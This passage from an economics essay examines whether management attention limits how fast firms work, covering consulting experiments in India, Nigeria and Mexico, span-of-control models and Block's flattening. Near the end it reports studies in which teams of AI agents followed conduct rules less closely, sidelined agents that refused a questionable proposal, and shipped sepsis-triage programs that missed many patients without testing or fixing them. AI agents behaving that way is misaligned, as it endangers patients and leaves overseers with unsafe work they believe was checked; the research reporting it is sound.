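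### How much faster the mills worked

Quality improved first. Defects started to fall about five weeks after the consultants arrived, when they began implementing their recommendations, and the treatment cut defects by about a third on average. Managers could now spot a faulty loom in the daily figures and deal with it at the next day's meeting, where previously it could spoil cloth for several weeks.

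Managers responded many times faster, but the mills' output rose by only 9.4% compared with the control firms, according to *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018). Total factor productivity rose by 16.6%, partly because the mills needed less yarn in stock and fewer people to mend faulty cloth. The researchers estimate that annual profits roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000 per plant.

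The rise in output is the best guide to speed because the treatment didn't lead the firms to buy looms or hire workers. A mill that used to take 100 days to weave a large order would now take about 91, making it 1.09 times as fast.

Yarn stocks fell by about 16%. The mills had held around four months' supply, so yarn now waited nearly three weeks less before anyone used it. Customers may not have received their cloth any sooner, since most of that waiting could happen before they ordered. The fall became clear only after about 30 weeks, because the mills first had to use up or sell old yarn.

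The extra consulting took little time compared with the work of the plant. A typical plant had about 130 employees, who would work about 260,000 hours a year at 2,000 hours each. The treated plants got 508 more hours of consulting than the controls, about 0.2% of that total. The first few hundred hours of good management were therefore very valuable.

Further hours would probably have achieved less, because the plants had started with the practices that were easiest to introduce or seemed most profitable. If each remaining practice had helped as much as those the plants adopted, going from 26% of the practices to all of them would have raised output by about 27%. A mill would then finish a fixed order 1.27 times as fast, close to the 1.25 that the survey evidence suggested for a badly managed US plant. The true figure could be higher if the practices work better in combination. The 38 practices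 also don't include strategic decisions, such as which markets to enter.

Twenty plants is a small sample, but the plants kept weekly records, and every treated plant improved its quality and output. The consultants collected the data and had an interest in good results, so a member of the research team visited about every two months to go through the figures with the firms' directors. The control plants had consultants on site too, so being watched is unlikely to explain the difference.

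### What held the owners back

The researchers also asked the consultants to record why each plant wasn't using the practices it lacked. At the start, the main problem was ignorance. Plants weren't using about 15% of the practices because nobody there had heard of them. Mistaken beliefs about familiar practices were a bigger obstacle, accounting for slightly over 45% of the initial failures to adopt. Many owners, for instance, thought their quality was already good because they compared it with that of other local mills.

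The owners' time became important once the consultants had convinced them that a practice was worthwhile. They already worked an average of 68 hours a week and often still took several months to introduce the practice. Some also procrastinated. An extra ten hours a week might have saved months for an owner who had just been persuaded to record defects, but would have done little for one who saw no reason to.

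Once in place, the new practices saved the owners time. The consultants gave no advice on delegation, but owners began to let plant managers make more decisions because daily figures on stock and output made theft easier to detect. At a plant with a typical improvement in its practices, the owner visited three times a week instead of daily and let the manager hire weavers and award small bonuses. Good management practices can therefore partly substitute for executives' time.

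The owners delegated much less in running the firm. In every firm, only family members had real power over finance, purchasing or operations. Owners worried that an outsider might, say, buy yarn from friends at inflated prices and take a kickback, and they had little hope of recovering the money through India's civil courts. Bloom (2011) describes the number of adult men in the family as "a binding constraint on growth". The owner of one of the best-managed firms told him he couldn't expand because he had "no sons, no brothers".

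The firms' sizes fit this explanation. The number of people a firm employed had a correlation of 0.689 with the number of brothers and sons its leading director had, but only 0.223 with its management score. With 17 firms, the second correlation is too weak to distinguish from zero. One treated firm was closing down when the researchers returned in 2017, because its owner had died without close male relatives to take over.

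This is some of the best evidence that a shortage of people at the top can stop a firm from growing. But a brother adds authority as well as time, because the owner trusts him to sign contracts and handle money. An AI adviser wouldn't replace him, though it might help if it made theft easy enough to detect that owners would promote outsiders.

### Nine years later

When the researchers revisited the mills in 2017, the treated plants were using 46% of the practices, down from 60% at the end of the original study. They had lost 40% of their improvement, while the control plants had lost about two thirds of their smaller improvement. The gap between the two groups was still about 20 percentage points.

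A change of plant manager explained well over half of the cases in which treated plants abandoned a practice. These managers worked below the family directors, so a firm can depend heavily on someone who isn't at the top.

Lack of directors' time also mattered. Across all the plants, directors and managers said they had dropped 12.4% of the practices since 2011. They attributed about three in ten of these losses (3.6% of the practices) to directors having less time for the plant, often because they were busy with another business. Several of the practices that plants were most likely to drop, such as meetings about defects, needed managers' attention every day. But no plant that adopted preventive maintenance gave it up.

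Treated firms remained more productive. By 2017 they had 51% more looms per employee than they would have had without the treatment, which meant an estimated 35% more output per worker. But much of this gain may have come from employing fewer people, which wouldn't have sped up orders. Treated firms had an estimated 23% fewer employees and 16% more looms, although neither change was statistically significant.

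The gains should have kept growing if better management were still changing how the mills worked, but there was no clear sign that they did. The estimated gain in looms per employee was larger in 2017 than in 2011, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had stayed the same. Every treated plant was using fewer of the practices in 2017 than in 2011, so none had started the continuous improvement that Toyota is known for. But treated firms had hired more consultants of their own and adopted better marketing practices, which weren't part of the original advice.

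Owners also copied some practices to their other plants without further help from the consultants, and by 2017 those plants were managed about as well as the treated ones. But practices hardly spread between the firms in the study, even though they were in the same industry and area.

### Paying someone else to do the work

The Indian consultants saved the owners time but also took up some of it. In *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, Anderson and McKenzie (2022) tested ways for small Nigerian firms that lacked finance and marketing skills to get this work done without the owner having to become an expert. They trained some owners in a classroom, gave others a personal consultant, helped a third group hire a worker with the skills, and helped a fourth outsource the work to a professional.

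Hiring and outsourcing both worked better than training. They also did at least as well as consulting, at half the cost, and the firms' sales and profits grew faster over the following two years. One would expect this if an owner's time is the constraint, because an owner who learns to market her products online still has to find the hours to do it, while a specialist can do the work for her.

But a specialist is probably also better at marketing than an owner who has just taken a course, so the results fit a shortage of skill as well as a shortage of time. The comparison with consulting doesn't settle the question either. If the owners had the skill but not the time, hiring someone should clearly have beaten paying for advice, yet the clearest advantage of hiring was that it cost less.

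A better test would give some owners an assistant with no special skills to take over their routine work. If those firms grew as fast as firms that hired a marketer, the owner's hours would look like the main constraint. If they grew no faster than firms that got no help, the specialists' knowledge would look more important.

The Nigerian results suggest that AI may help an owner more by doing a task for her than by teaching her to do it, which is in line with Ide and Talamàs's model. But much of the specialists' work was carrying out tasks rather than managing, so their success doesn't show how much unlimited management would achieve on its own.

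### Consultants in Mexico and training trips to America

Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, ran a larger experiment with 432 firms in Puebla, Mexico. They randomly chose 150 to receive subsidised consulting from one of nine local companies. Each of the 150 was to meet its consultant for four hours a week for a year, about 200 hours in all.

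Total factor productivity and returns on assets improved within a year of the programme, while employment growth took two to three years to appear. Using social security records, Bruhn and colleagues found that treated firms still had about 50% more employees than untreated firms five years after the programme. The practices that improved varied a lot from firm to firm.

A 50% increase in employment is much larger than any gain in speed in the Indian mills, but a bigger firm doesn't necessarily finish each job sooner. The firms grew only after a delay, which suggests that the consultants did more than temporarily relieve busy owners. If the consultants had only supplied extra hours, the benefit should have been largest during the year of meetings and then faded.

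The owners or managers who attended the meetings had less time for everything else. The same was true of Italian managers who travelled to the United States in the 1950s for training sponsored by the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. The economist Michela Giorcelli compared firms that took part with firms that applied but didn't receive the training. According to Bloom and colleagues, she found that the participating firms were 15.3% more productive after one year and 31.2% more productive after ten, and that they performed better for at least 15 years.

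The Italian firms lost some of their managers' time, gained knowledge and became more productive. This supports the view that good practice was scarcer than executive hours, at least in post-war Italy. The comparison with other applicants makes it less likely that the firms did well simply because their managers were keen to improve. It is less reliable than a randomised experiment, because the firms that got the training might have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

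During the Second World War, the United States had run its own training programme, Training Within Industry, which gave supervisors in war factories short courses on how to instruct workers, treat them fairly and improve working methods. Factories were taking on large numbers of inexperienced workers, and someone on the shop floor had to teach them. The programme therefore mainly addressed a shortage of managerial skill several layers below the chief executive.

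| Programme | Management added | Gain | Delay before the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, consulting | 733 hours per plant, against 225 for controls | Output up 9.4%; total factor productivity up 16.6% | Fewer defects from about week 5; clearly lower stocks from about week 30 |
| Nigeria, hiring or outsourcing | A specialist's time, instead of training for the owner | Faster growth in sales and profits | Measured over two years |
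| Mexico, consulting | About 200 hours per firm over a year | Higher productivity and returns; about 50% more employees | Productivity within a year; employment after two to three years |
| Italy, training trips | New knowledge, at the cost of managers' time away | Productivity up 15.3%, then 31.2% | One year, then ten years |

The gains don't simply rise with the number of hours. The Mexican firms got fewer hours than even the control plants in India, but still grew a great deal. This makes it hard to estimate what a thousand or a million hours would achieve. The programmes also differed in what they taught, how good the teachers were and how badly the firms had been managed before.

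In each case, at least some of the benefits took months or years to arrive. In India, the consultants usually knew what to recommend within a month, but directors wanted to see a change work on a few machines before trying it throughout the factory. Bloom and colleagues add that people in consulting and private equity say a turnaround typically takes 18 months to three years. An AI system might shorten the diagnosis from a month to a day. To speed up implementation as much, it would also have to win people's trust much faster than the consultants did.

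### When managers spend too long on a project

More management can also be harmful if it takes up the time of the people doing the work. In *The Management of Knowledge Work*, Dessein, Lo and colleagues studied monthly timesheets from 2004 to 2016 from the architectural design business of a large Japanese firm. The timesheets cover about 5,000 jobs, such as drawing up the initial plans for a building or preparing its construction documents.

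The typical manager was running about 17 jobs at once. Managers averaged about nine hours a month on each job, while their teams averaged 290. Managers' involvement tended to peak 23% of the way through a job, and their teams' hours peaked later, at 35%. Managers seem to have worked out early what the client wanted and who should do what, then left most of the execution to the architects. An hour of a manager's time was probably more useful at the beginning of a job than near the end.

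Dessein and colleagues used each job's characteristics to predict how many hours a manager would spend on it. They treated this prediction as the ideal and measured how much the manager's actual hours differed from it each month. Jobs with larger differences took more team hours and made less profit, whether the manager spent too much time or too little. Among jobs with the same revenue, those with a 10% larger total difference cost about 1% more.

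This is a correlation, and a difficult client could easily cause both the extra meetings with the manager and the extra work for the team. Dessein et al. therefore also made an estimate using the ages of the manager's colleagues. Managers whose colleagues were further from retirement tended to get more jobs, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of any one job. This estimate was more than four times as large as the first. But having more jobs could raise costs in other ways, for instance by making the manager's decisions worse, so the estimate doesn't prove that the wrong number of hours was the cause.

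The prediction also only reflects what managers usually did. If all of them were too busy to give their jobs enough attention, the supposed ideal would be too low, so the study can't show whether the whole firm would have done better with twice as many managers.

Managers with younger colleagues had more jobs to run, but Dessein and colleagues found little sign that this slowed each job. When managers were busier, their teams put in more hours, especially early on. The firm seems to have made up for the shortage of managers' time mainly by using more of its architects' time, rather than by delaying jobs. Jobs did progress more slowly when the whole department had more work, perhaps because there weren't enough architects.

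If too much management does cause extra work, how a firm uses unlimited AI management would matter a great deal. An AI manager could save architects hours of waiting by answering their questions immediately, but it would use up their time if it asked each of them for an update every morning. The problem would be worse because the AI could keep asking indefinitely.

### Would well-managed firms gain as much?

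The Indian mills would have ranked among the largest 2% of US manufacturers by employment, but they were badly managed. They scored an average of 2.60 on the World Management Survey's scale, compared with 3.33 for US firms. Even the best plant used only 55% of the 38 practices before the consultants came. Many American factories had been using such practices for decades and would gain nothing from consultants who recommended them.

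The owners also faced little pressure to improve. A 50% tariff on imported fabric protected them from Chinese competitors, and well-managed local rivals couldn't easily expand because they also had too few relatives to serve as managers. In a more competitive industry, a firm that let faulty looms run for weeks might already have gone out of business.

Results don't carry over reliably to much smaller firms either. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues report in *Management and Productivity in the Private Sector* that training programmes for very small businesses have had mixed effects, and that a few seem to have done harm. They suggest that a one-person business has little use for formal systems to track output or appraise staff. The advice may also be worse, since small firms usually get local consultants rather than an international company. In their follow-up on India, Bloom and colleagues mention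 two other experiments in which smaller firms received light consulting and gradually gave up the new practices over the next three years.

Firms that already use the best known practices might still gain a lot from better management, for two reasons. The survey evidence suggests that performance keeps rising with management scores even near the top of the scale. Leading firms also face more problems that nobody has solved before, with no standard routine to copy, so good judgement might be worth more to them than to a mill that needs to label its yarn.

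Bloom and colleagues note that many Japanese car firms cut their stocks from several months' supply to a few hours' by switching to just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them. This reduced the time parts spent waiting by far more than the 16% fall in yarn stocks did at the Indian mills. But those firms had to change how they and their suppliers worked, which is much harder than adopting a list of practices that are already standard elsewhere.

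The experiments in India, Nigeria and Mexico can't show how often unlimited management would lead to a redesign on that scale, because the consultants were mostly helping firms catch up. A similar experiment at a leading chipmaker or carmaker would be more informative, especially if the researchers recorded how long each project took. It would have to add good managers with real authority, because more recommendations might change very little at a firm that already knows the standard practices.

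## How far one leader's attention can be stretched: spans of control, layers and coordination

A firm that can't find more good managers may still get more out of the ones it has by widening each manager's span of control, the number of people who report directly to that manager. If every manager has a span of eight, directing 4,096 workers (8 × 8 × 8 × 8) takes four levels of management and 585 managers. With a span of 16, it takes three levels and 273 managers.

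Leaders start delegating because they run out of time. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999), a theoretical paper on authority, describes owners who have the final say over everything but lack the time to decide it all themselves. They pass some decisions to subordinates, who soon run short of time too and delegate further. The more effort the firm spends keeping everyone's work consistent, the less this delegation extends the owners' attention.

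### Spreading talent over a larger team

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, explained why some firms are much bigger than others by assuming that people differ in managerial talent. In the simple version that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, use to explain his model, a firm has one manager, and

output = α × n^θ

where α is the manager's talent and n is the number of workers. The exponent θ is below 1 and sets how quickly the benefit of one manager's direction thins out as the team grows. If θ is 0.8, doubling the team raises output by 74%.

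A manager's talent multiplies the whole team's output, so better managers run larger teams. A manager hires until one more worker would add only enough output to cover the wage. If output is proportional to talent, α, times team size raised to the power θ, the best team size is proportional to α^(1/(1 − θ)). With θ at 0.8, a manager who is 10% more talented should have a team 61% larger.

The formula also shows how much a firm could gain from more managers. If α is 1, a single manager with 1,000 workers produces 251 units. Ten equally talented managers with 100 workers each would produce 398 in total, or 58% more. In terms of the earlier production function, the elasticity of substitution is 1 and management has a weight of 20%, so the gain from adding managers has no upper limit but grows slowly.

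Lucas's model leaves out the time people spend waiting for answers, so it can't be used to estimate how long a project takes. The scarce resource in the model is managerial talent rather than managers' hours, so an AI manager would help only if it were about as good as the people already running firms.

### Passing up only the hard problems

Garicano's hierarchy, in which workers solve the common problems and pass up the rare ones, gives a more exact account of how far one person's time can go. Let F be the share of problems that workers solve themselves. Let h be the time a manager needs to deal with a problem from below, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on each problem. A manager with n workers has enough time only if

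n × (1 − F) × h ≤ 1

If workers pass up 10% of their problems, and the manager spends half as long on each of these as a worker spends per problem, one manager can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.5) = 20 workers. Halving the manager's time per problem, perhaps because an AI system has already collected the relevant facts, raises this to 40, as does training the workers to pass up only 5% of problems. Doing both raises it to 80.

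Extra layers of managers can let one chief executive serve many more workers. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, who pass 10% of their problems to the first layer of managers. If that layer solves 80% of what it receives, 2% of all problems reach the second layer. If the second layer solves 90% of those, only 0.2% reach the chief executive. The firm then needs 50 managers in the first layer, ten in the second and one chief executive. Without the two layers of managers, the same chief executive could serve only 20 workers.

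There is some evidence that firms do organise themselves this way. Garicano and Hubbard, whose work Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg review, found that more knowledgeable lawyers in US law firms lead larger teams.

The multiplication works only if people can tell when they are stuck, and if they lack knowledge rather than authority. A worker who confidently solves the wrong problem won't ask a manager for help. If only the chief executive can sign a contract, every contract goes to the top, however well the middle managers understand it.

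### Wider spans or shorter waits

A manager with exactly 20 workers in the example above would have no free time at all, and the queue outside the door would grow without limit whenever several hard problems came in together. Garicano's condition describes how many people a manager can serve, but how long they wait depends on how much slack the manager has. If problems arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the standard queueing formula is

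average wait = help time × u/(1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the manager is busy.

Suppose a worker takes eight hours on each problem and a manager takes four hours to help with one. A job consists of ten problems that must be solved in order, and one of the ten goes to the manager. Workers have other jobs to do while they wait. Now suppose AI halves the time the manager needs.

| Situation | Workers per manager | Share of time manager is busy | Average wait for the manager | Time to finish the job |
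|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 18 | 90% | 36 hours | 120 hours |
| Help time halved, same team | 18 | 45% | 1.6 hours | 84 hours |
| Help time halved, team doubled | 36 | 90% | 18 hours | 100 hours |

If the firm keeps the same team, the improvement makes the job 1.43 times as fast, close to the limit of 1.5 that instant help would allow. If the firm instead uses the improvement to double each manager's span, the job is only 1.2 times as fast. The firm then saves on salaries but loses nearly half the possible time savings.

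So a wider span isn't evidence that a firm has become faster. The firm may even become slower if it widens its spans by more than the new tools justify.

### What layers and extra people cost

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that a hierarchy loses some control with each layer it adds, because managers pass on only part of what their superiors intended. *Effort Complementarity and Firm Size* (2013) lists this loss of control among the main technological explanations for why firms stop growing. If 90% of the chief executive's intention survives each step down, 73% survives three steps and 66% survives four. Better managers at the top would improve the original instruction, but part of it would still be lost at each step.

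Loss of control matters most when people can learn what the firm wants only from their own boss, or when they would rather do something else. It matters less when the boss can check the result directly. The owners of the Indian weaving mills, for example, let plant managers make more decisions once daily figures made theft easier to spot.

Layers of management can reduce delay because they let many people work in parallel, according to Roy Radner's 1993 work, which Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg mention and which treats an organisation as a way of processing information. Suppose an executive needs the gist of 64 reports that each take an hour to read. An executive working alone would need 64 hours. If eight assistants each read eight reports and write a summary that takes an hour to read, the executive has the answer after 16 hours, ignoring the time spent writing.

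A better arrangement is for everyone to keep reading while they wait for other people's summaries. With 32 people, including the executive, this takes seven hours. Adding more readers can't shorten it, because someone has to combine the summaries in sequence, and doubling the number of reports adds another hour. Even a firm with unlimited managers would therefore have some delay, though much less than 64 hours.

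This works for information that people can summarise without losing what matters, such as sales figures, but it works badly when nobody below would think to include the important fact. It also doesn't apply to approvals. If four levels of managers each have to sign a request, each level adds a wait.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 software, described another cost in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing programmers have to stop and train the newcomers, as Penrose's managers do, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people has

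n(n − 1)/2

possible channels between pairs. Five people have ten channels, ten have 45, and 50 have 1,225.

Suppose each pair of colleagues has to talk for half an hour a week. In a team of ten, each person loses 4.5 hours of a 40-hour week. In a team of 40, each loses 19.5 hours, and the team's total output is near its maximum. With 80 people, talking takes up nearly the whole week. If AI halved the time each pair needed, the best team size and the maximum output would both roughly double.

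Brooks's law applies only when people join late and everyone's work is connected to everyone else's. It doesn't apply to 50 translators who each work on a different book. A team of 50 that sends everything through one coordinator falls between these cases, with 49 communication channels instead of 1,225. The coordinator has to handle all 49, which saves everyone else time but uses up the coordinator's attention.

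A common protocol, or shared set of rules, might avoid both problems. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that AI agents using one would each need only a single connection, so the work of connecting them would grow in proportion to the number of agents rather than the square of that number. The main burden would then be checking the agents' work. The arrangement can grow with little extra effort if reviewers can check each piece separately, using tests they already have. But if a change in one piece can break any of the others, the effort again rises with the number of pairs. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, and they offer predictions to test rather than data.

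### How many people report to the chief executive

Large US firms have greatly widened their chief executives' spans of control. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Rajan and Wulf studied more than 300 of these firms from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose significantly, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. In *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (2014), Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found that the number of direct reports doubled between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. Most of the added managers ran a function such as finance or marketing for the whole firm, rather than a business of their own.

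These figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how many people one executive can direct, but they are weaker evidence on whether attention is scarce. A chief executive with twice as many direct reports has half as much time for each, though each may need less time if information has improved. A firm-wide head of finance may also save the chief executive work by settling questions that several division heads would otherwise have escalated.

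*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Bloom and co-authors in which information technology tended to move decisions down the hierarchy and communication technology tended to move them up. Garicano's condition suggests that this is because workers who can look things up pass fewer problems to their managers, while communication technology makes it easier to ask for help. An AI assistant that answers workers' questions and briefs their boss could move decisions in both directions.

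Firms that adopt AI seem to become flatter. Farach cites Ewens and Giroud, who found in a 2025 study of more than 3,100 listed US firms that firms reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. He also cites Babina and colleagues, who found that the share of middle and senior staff fell at firms that invested in AI. Neither result shows that work moved faster, since a firm can remove a layer simply to save money.

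In poor countries, many owners hardly delegate. Akcigit, Alp and Peters, in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation* (2021), modelled entrepreneurs who have a fixed amount of time and must hire outside managers to grow beyond what they can run themselves. Using data on plants in India and the United States, they estimated that obstacles to delegation account for 11% of the difference in income per person between the two countries. This is consistent with the Indian family firms that stopped growing when they ran out of male relatives. But it isn't fully independent evidence, because the economists used results from the Indian consulting experiment to set important parts of the model.

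Eleven percent of such a large gap is a lot of money, but most of the gap has other causes. Akcigit, Alp and Peters also found that the same obstacles would do more damage in the United States, where firms are larger and have more to delegate. Being able to delegate helps firms most when they already have other reasons to grow.

### AI as a worker and AI as a manager

AI could enter one of Garicano's hierarchies at the bottom, where it would attempt problems, or above, where it would help people who got stuck. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show that this makes a large difference to the shape of firms. In their model, z is the share of problems that a worker can solve, so a manager can serve

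n = 1/(h × (1 − z))

workers. If AI workers can solve 80% of problems and h is 0.5, one person can supervise ten of them. If they can solve 98%, one person can supervise 100.

When AI knows about as much as a typical worker, it makes routine work cheap and increases the demand for people to supervise it. The best human workers become managers, but they know less than the existing managers, so the new firms are smaller and less productive than the ones they replace. When AI knows about as much as a manager, the least knowledgeable managers go back to routine work and firms become larger, more productive and less centralised.

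Both results assume that computing power is scarce relative to its possible uses. Ide and Talamàs also consider what happens when it is so plentiful that its price falls to zero. AI then attempts every problem first, and people who can solve harder problems than the AI spend all their time on the ones it couldn't solve.

Those people could easily become busier. Suppose a firm used to work on 1,000 problems a month and referred 10% of them up to its experts, who saw 100. With AI, it works on 10,000 a month and refers only 2%, so the experts see 200. Attention at the top has become scarcer because the firm takes on ten times as many problems, even though each one is only a fifth as likely to be referred.

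More AI of the same ability wouldn't shorten the queue, but AI that could solve the remaining problems would. The model is based only on knowledge, though, and leaves out authority. Some of the 200 problems may reach a person because the AI doesn't know the answer, and others because the firm won't let it decide.

### A limit to wider spans

Farach's model allows for decisions that still need a person. Each worker takes up a fraction c of a manager's time, which falls as the firm's AI improves:

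c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the fraction without AI, K is the amount of AI and γ is how well AI saves managers' time. The floor, f, is the time spent on consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out first. Farach's example is a newspaper editor who can let AI draft routine briefs but still has to decide whether to run a disputed story.

The largest span a manager can handle is 1/c. It widens as AI improves but never exceeds 1/f. Suppose each worker takes an eighth of a manager's time at first, and 2% of it goes on decisions that AI can't take over:

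| AI's effect on coordination (γK) | Manager's time per worker | Largest span |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 1 | 7.3% | 14 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 34 |
| 100 | 2.1% | 48 |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | 50 |

The gain for an existing team is also limited. In this model, when a team is as large as its manager can handle, coordination uses half its effective labour. If the team in the example stays at eight people, unlimited AI multiplies its effective labour by 1.7, or by 2 if the floor is zero.

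Farach assumes the floor exists but doesn't measure it. He cites a benchmark on which AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. He accepts that this doesn't show how high the floor is in real firms. A firm can also lower the floor by trying several options at once. A software company could use AI to build both versions of a product and compare them, instead of having to judge in advance which would be better. SpaceX couldn't have done that as cheaply with a carbon-fibre rocket and a steel one.

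Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, find instead that spans narrow in the first few years and widen later. In their model, AI makes convincing mistakes that only people with the right expertise can catch. Suppose an expert supports 20 workers, and AI takes over half of their routine work. The firm now needs only ten workers, but it still needs the expert for the hard problems, so the span falls to ten. The span widens again only when AI and better-chosen workers reduce the number of hard problems.

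Xu and colleagues therefore warn firms against removing managers too soon. A firm that flattens its hierarchy while AI still makes many mistakes could run short of people to check the AI's work, as has happened with reviewers of AI-written code.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) are also cautious in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. In their model, AI leads to fewer layers only if the firm can remove a layer without raising its lowest achievable cost, including the cost of errors and legal risk. Managers would have to find out whether their own firm meets that condition.

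### Block's plan to do without middle managers

The payments company Block is trying the flatter structure. In February 2026 it laid off 4,000 people, about 40% of its staff (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*). Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, said the business was strong and that AI tools combined with smaller, flatter teams had made a new way of working possible.

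A month later, Dorsey and Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia explained the plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They write that "companies move fast or slow based on information flow". They think a leader can manage only three to eight people, so large organisations need many layers, and each layer slows information down. Block's staff work remotely and leave a record of nearly everything they do. AI would use those records to maintain a "world model" of what people are building, what is stuck and where the money is going, so nobody has to wait for a manager to pass that information on.

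The plan has three roles. Individual contributors build and run the systems. Directly responsible individuals each own a problem for perhaps 90 days, such as why a certain kind of merchant is leaving, and have full authority to take people from other teams. Player-coaches replace managers and help colleagues develop while still writing code or designing products.

Much of this addresses a shortage of authority rather than attention. Someone who can take engineers from three teams without asking doesn't need the chief executive to settle disputes over them. But if two such people want the same engineer in the same week, someone still has to decide who gets the engineer. Dorsey and Botha leave ethical decisions, new situations and the highest-stakes choices to people, which closely matches Farach's floor.

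Their limit of eight is also doubtful. Many chief executives had more than eight direct reports even before modern AI, and Munis reports that Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager. If spans of 50 work well, a firm can remove most of its layers without a world model. If they work only because those employees need little direction, other firms may not be able to copy such wide spans.

Developments at Block since then are encouraging for its shareholders but provide little evidence about speed. In August, Dorsey said the company was developing and shipping products faster despite having cut nearly half its staff (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). He has an interest in that conclusion, and a stronger one since Block began selling its internal AI tools to other companies as Builderlab.

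In the third quarter, Block's gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, while it spent 11% less on product development, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). Block kept growing with far fewer people, but growth didn't accelerate, since it had been 24% in the last quarter before the layoffs. Adjusted operating income rose 92%, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost entirely to consumer lending, where new loans grew 40%. A lender can expand like that by approving more borrowers, whatever its management structure, and Block's loan losses were rising.

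A better test would compare how long Block took to build similar products before and after February, and how often it had to fix them. Dorsey and Botha expected parts of the new system to break before they worked.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Experiments with teams of AI agents give clearer evidence of what happens when attention is plentiful. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave business tasks to single agents and to teams whose agents all ran on the same model. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the model developer's rules of conduct less closely. When some agents in a consulting team refused to help with a questionable proposal, the others stopped emailing them. But refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference in conduct. Agents working on a small part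 of a task also tended to lose track of the limits on the whole task.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less, a combination the researchers had deliberately made impossible. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

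With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two less capable ones. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's behaviour was therefore hard to predict from how capable its members were.

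The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. On average across the models, a single agent caught 24 points more of the cases than a team did. The difference was only 4 points among runs that matched on testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. They account for much less of the gap on the news task.

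More communication and checking mostly failed to solve the problem. Teams still fell short of the single agent when coders reviewed each other's work, when the project manager reviewed everything, or when coders had to report any safety concern to the project manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Garicano's hierarchy is meant to work by passing problems up, but coders could report only the problems they noticed, and each was looking at one module.

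In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. The share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher for teams organised this way than for ordinary teams. Written requirements alone raised it by 15 points, and a responsible coder alone by 26.

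These experiments measured which goal the agents sacrificed, not how long they took, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Even so, the results are some evidence against Patel's idea that copies of one good executive could run a firm in parallel with little conflict. All nine agents were copies of one model and shared a goal. Together they could give the program far more attention than one agent could, yet they often missed a fault that one agent working alone would have found. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole program and the authority to change it helped most.

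## Whether physical and regulatory delays shrink under pressure from the top

Pennsylvania reopened a collapsed highway in 12 days, when experts had expected months, partly because one person was responsible for the whole job and had the authority to change it. The job involved demolition, asphalt and government contracts, which should take about as long under any boss if physical work and regulation set the pace.

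Three other projects have a similar reputation for speed: the Liberty cargo ships of the Second World War, the US government's Covid vaccine programme, and the first Colossus data centre, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Leaders' attention clearly helped in all four. But money, looser rules, and workers and parts taken from other projects also saved a lot of time.

### Interstate 95

On 11 June 2023 a tanker truck crashed in Philadelphia, and the fire destroyed a bridge on Interstate 95. Crews reopened the road in 12 days by filling the gap and paving over it. They used 8,000 cubic yards of foamed recycled glass, which was light enough not to disturb two sewers under the road, according to ENR's *How Philadelphia I-95 Span Destroyed by Fire Reopened in Just 12 Days*. Crews then built the permanent bridge in stages around the traffic. They finished it in May 2024, more than 11 months after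 the crash, according to *After Reopening I-95 in Just 12 Days* (2024), an announcement by PennDOT, the state's transport department.

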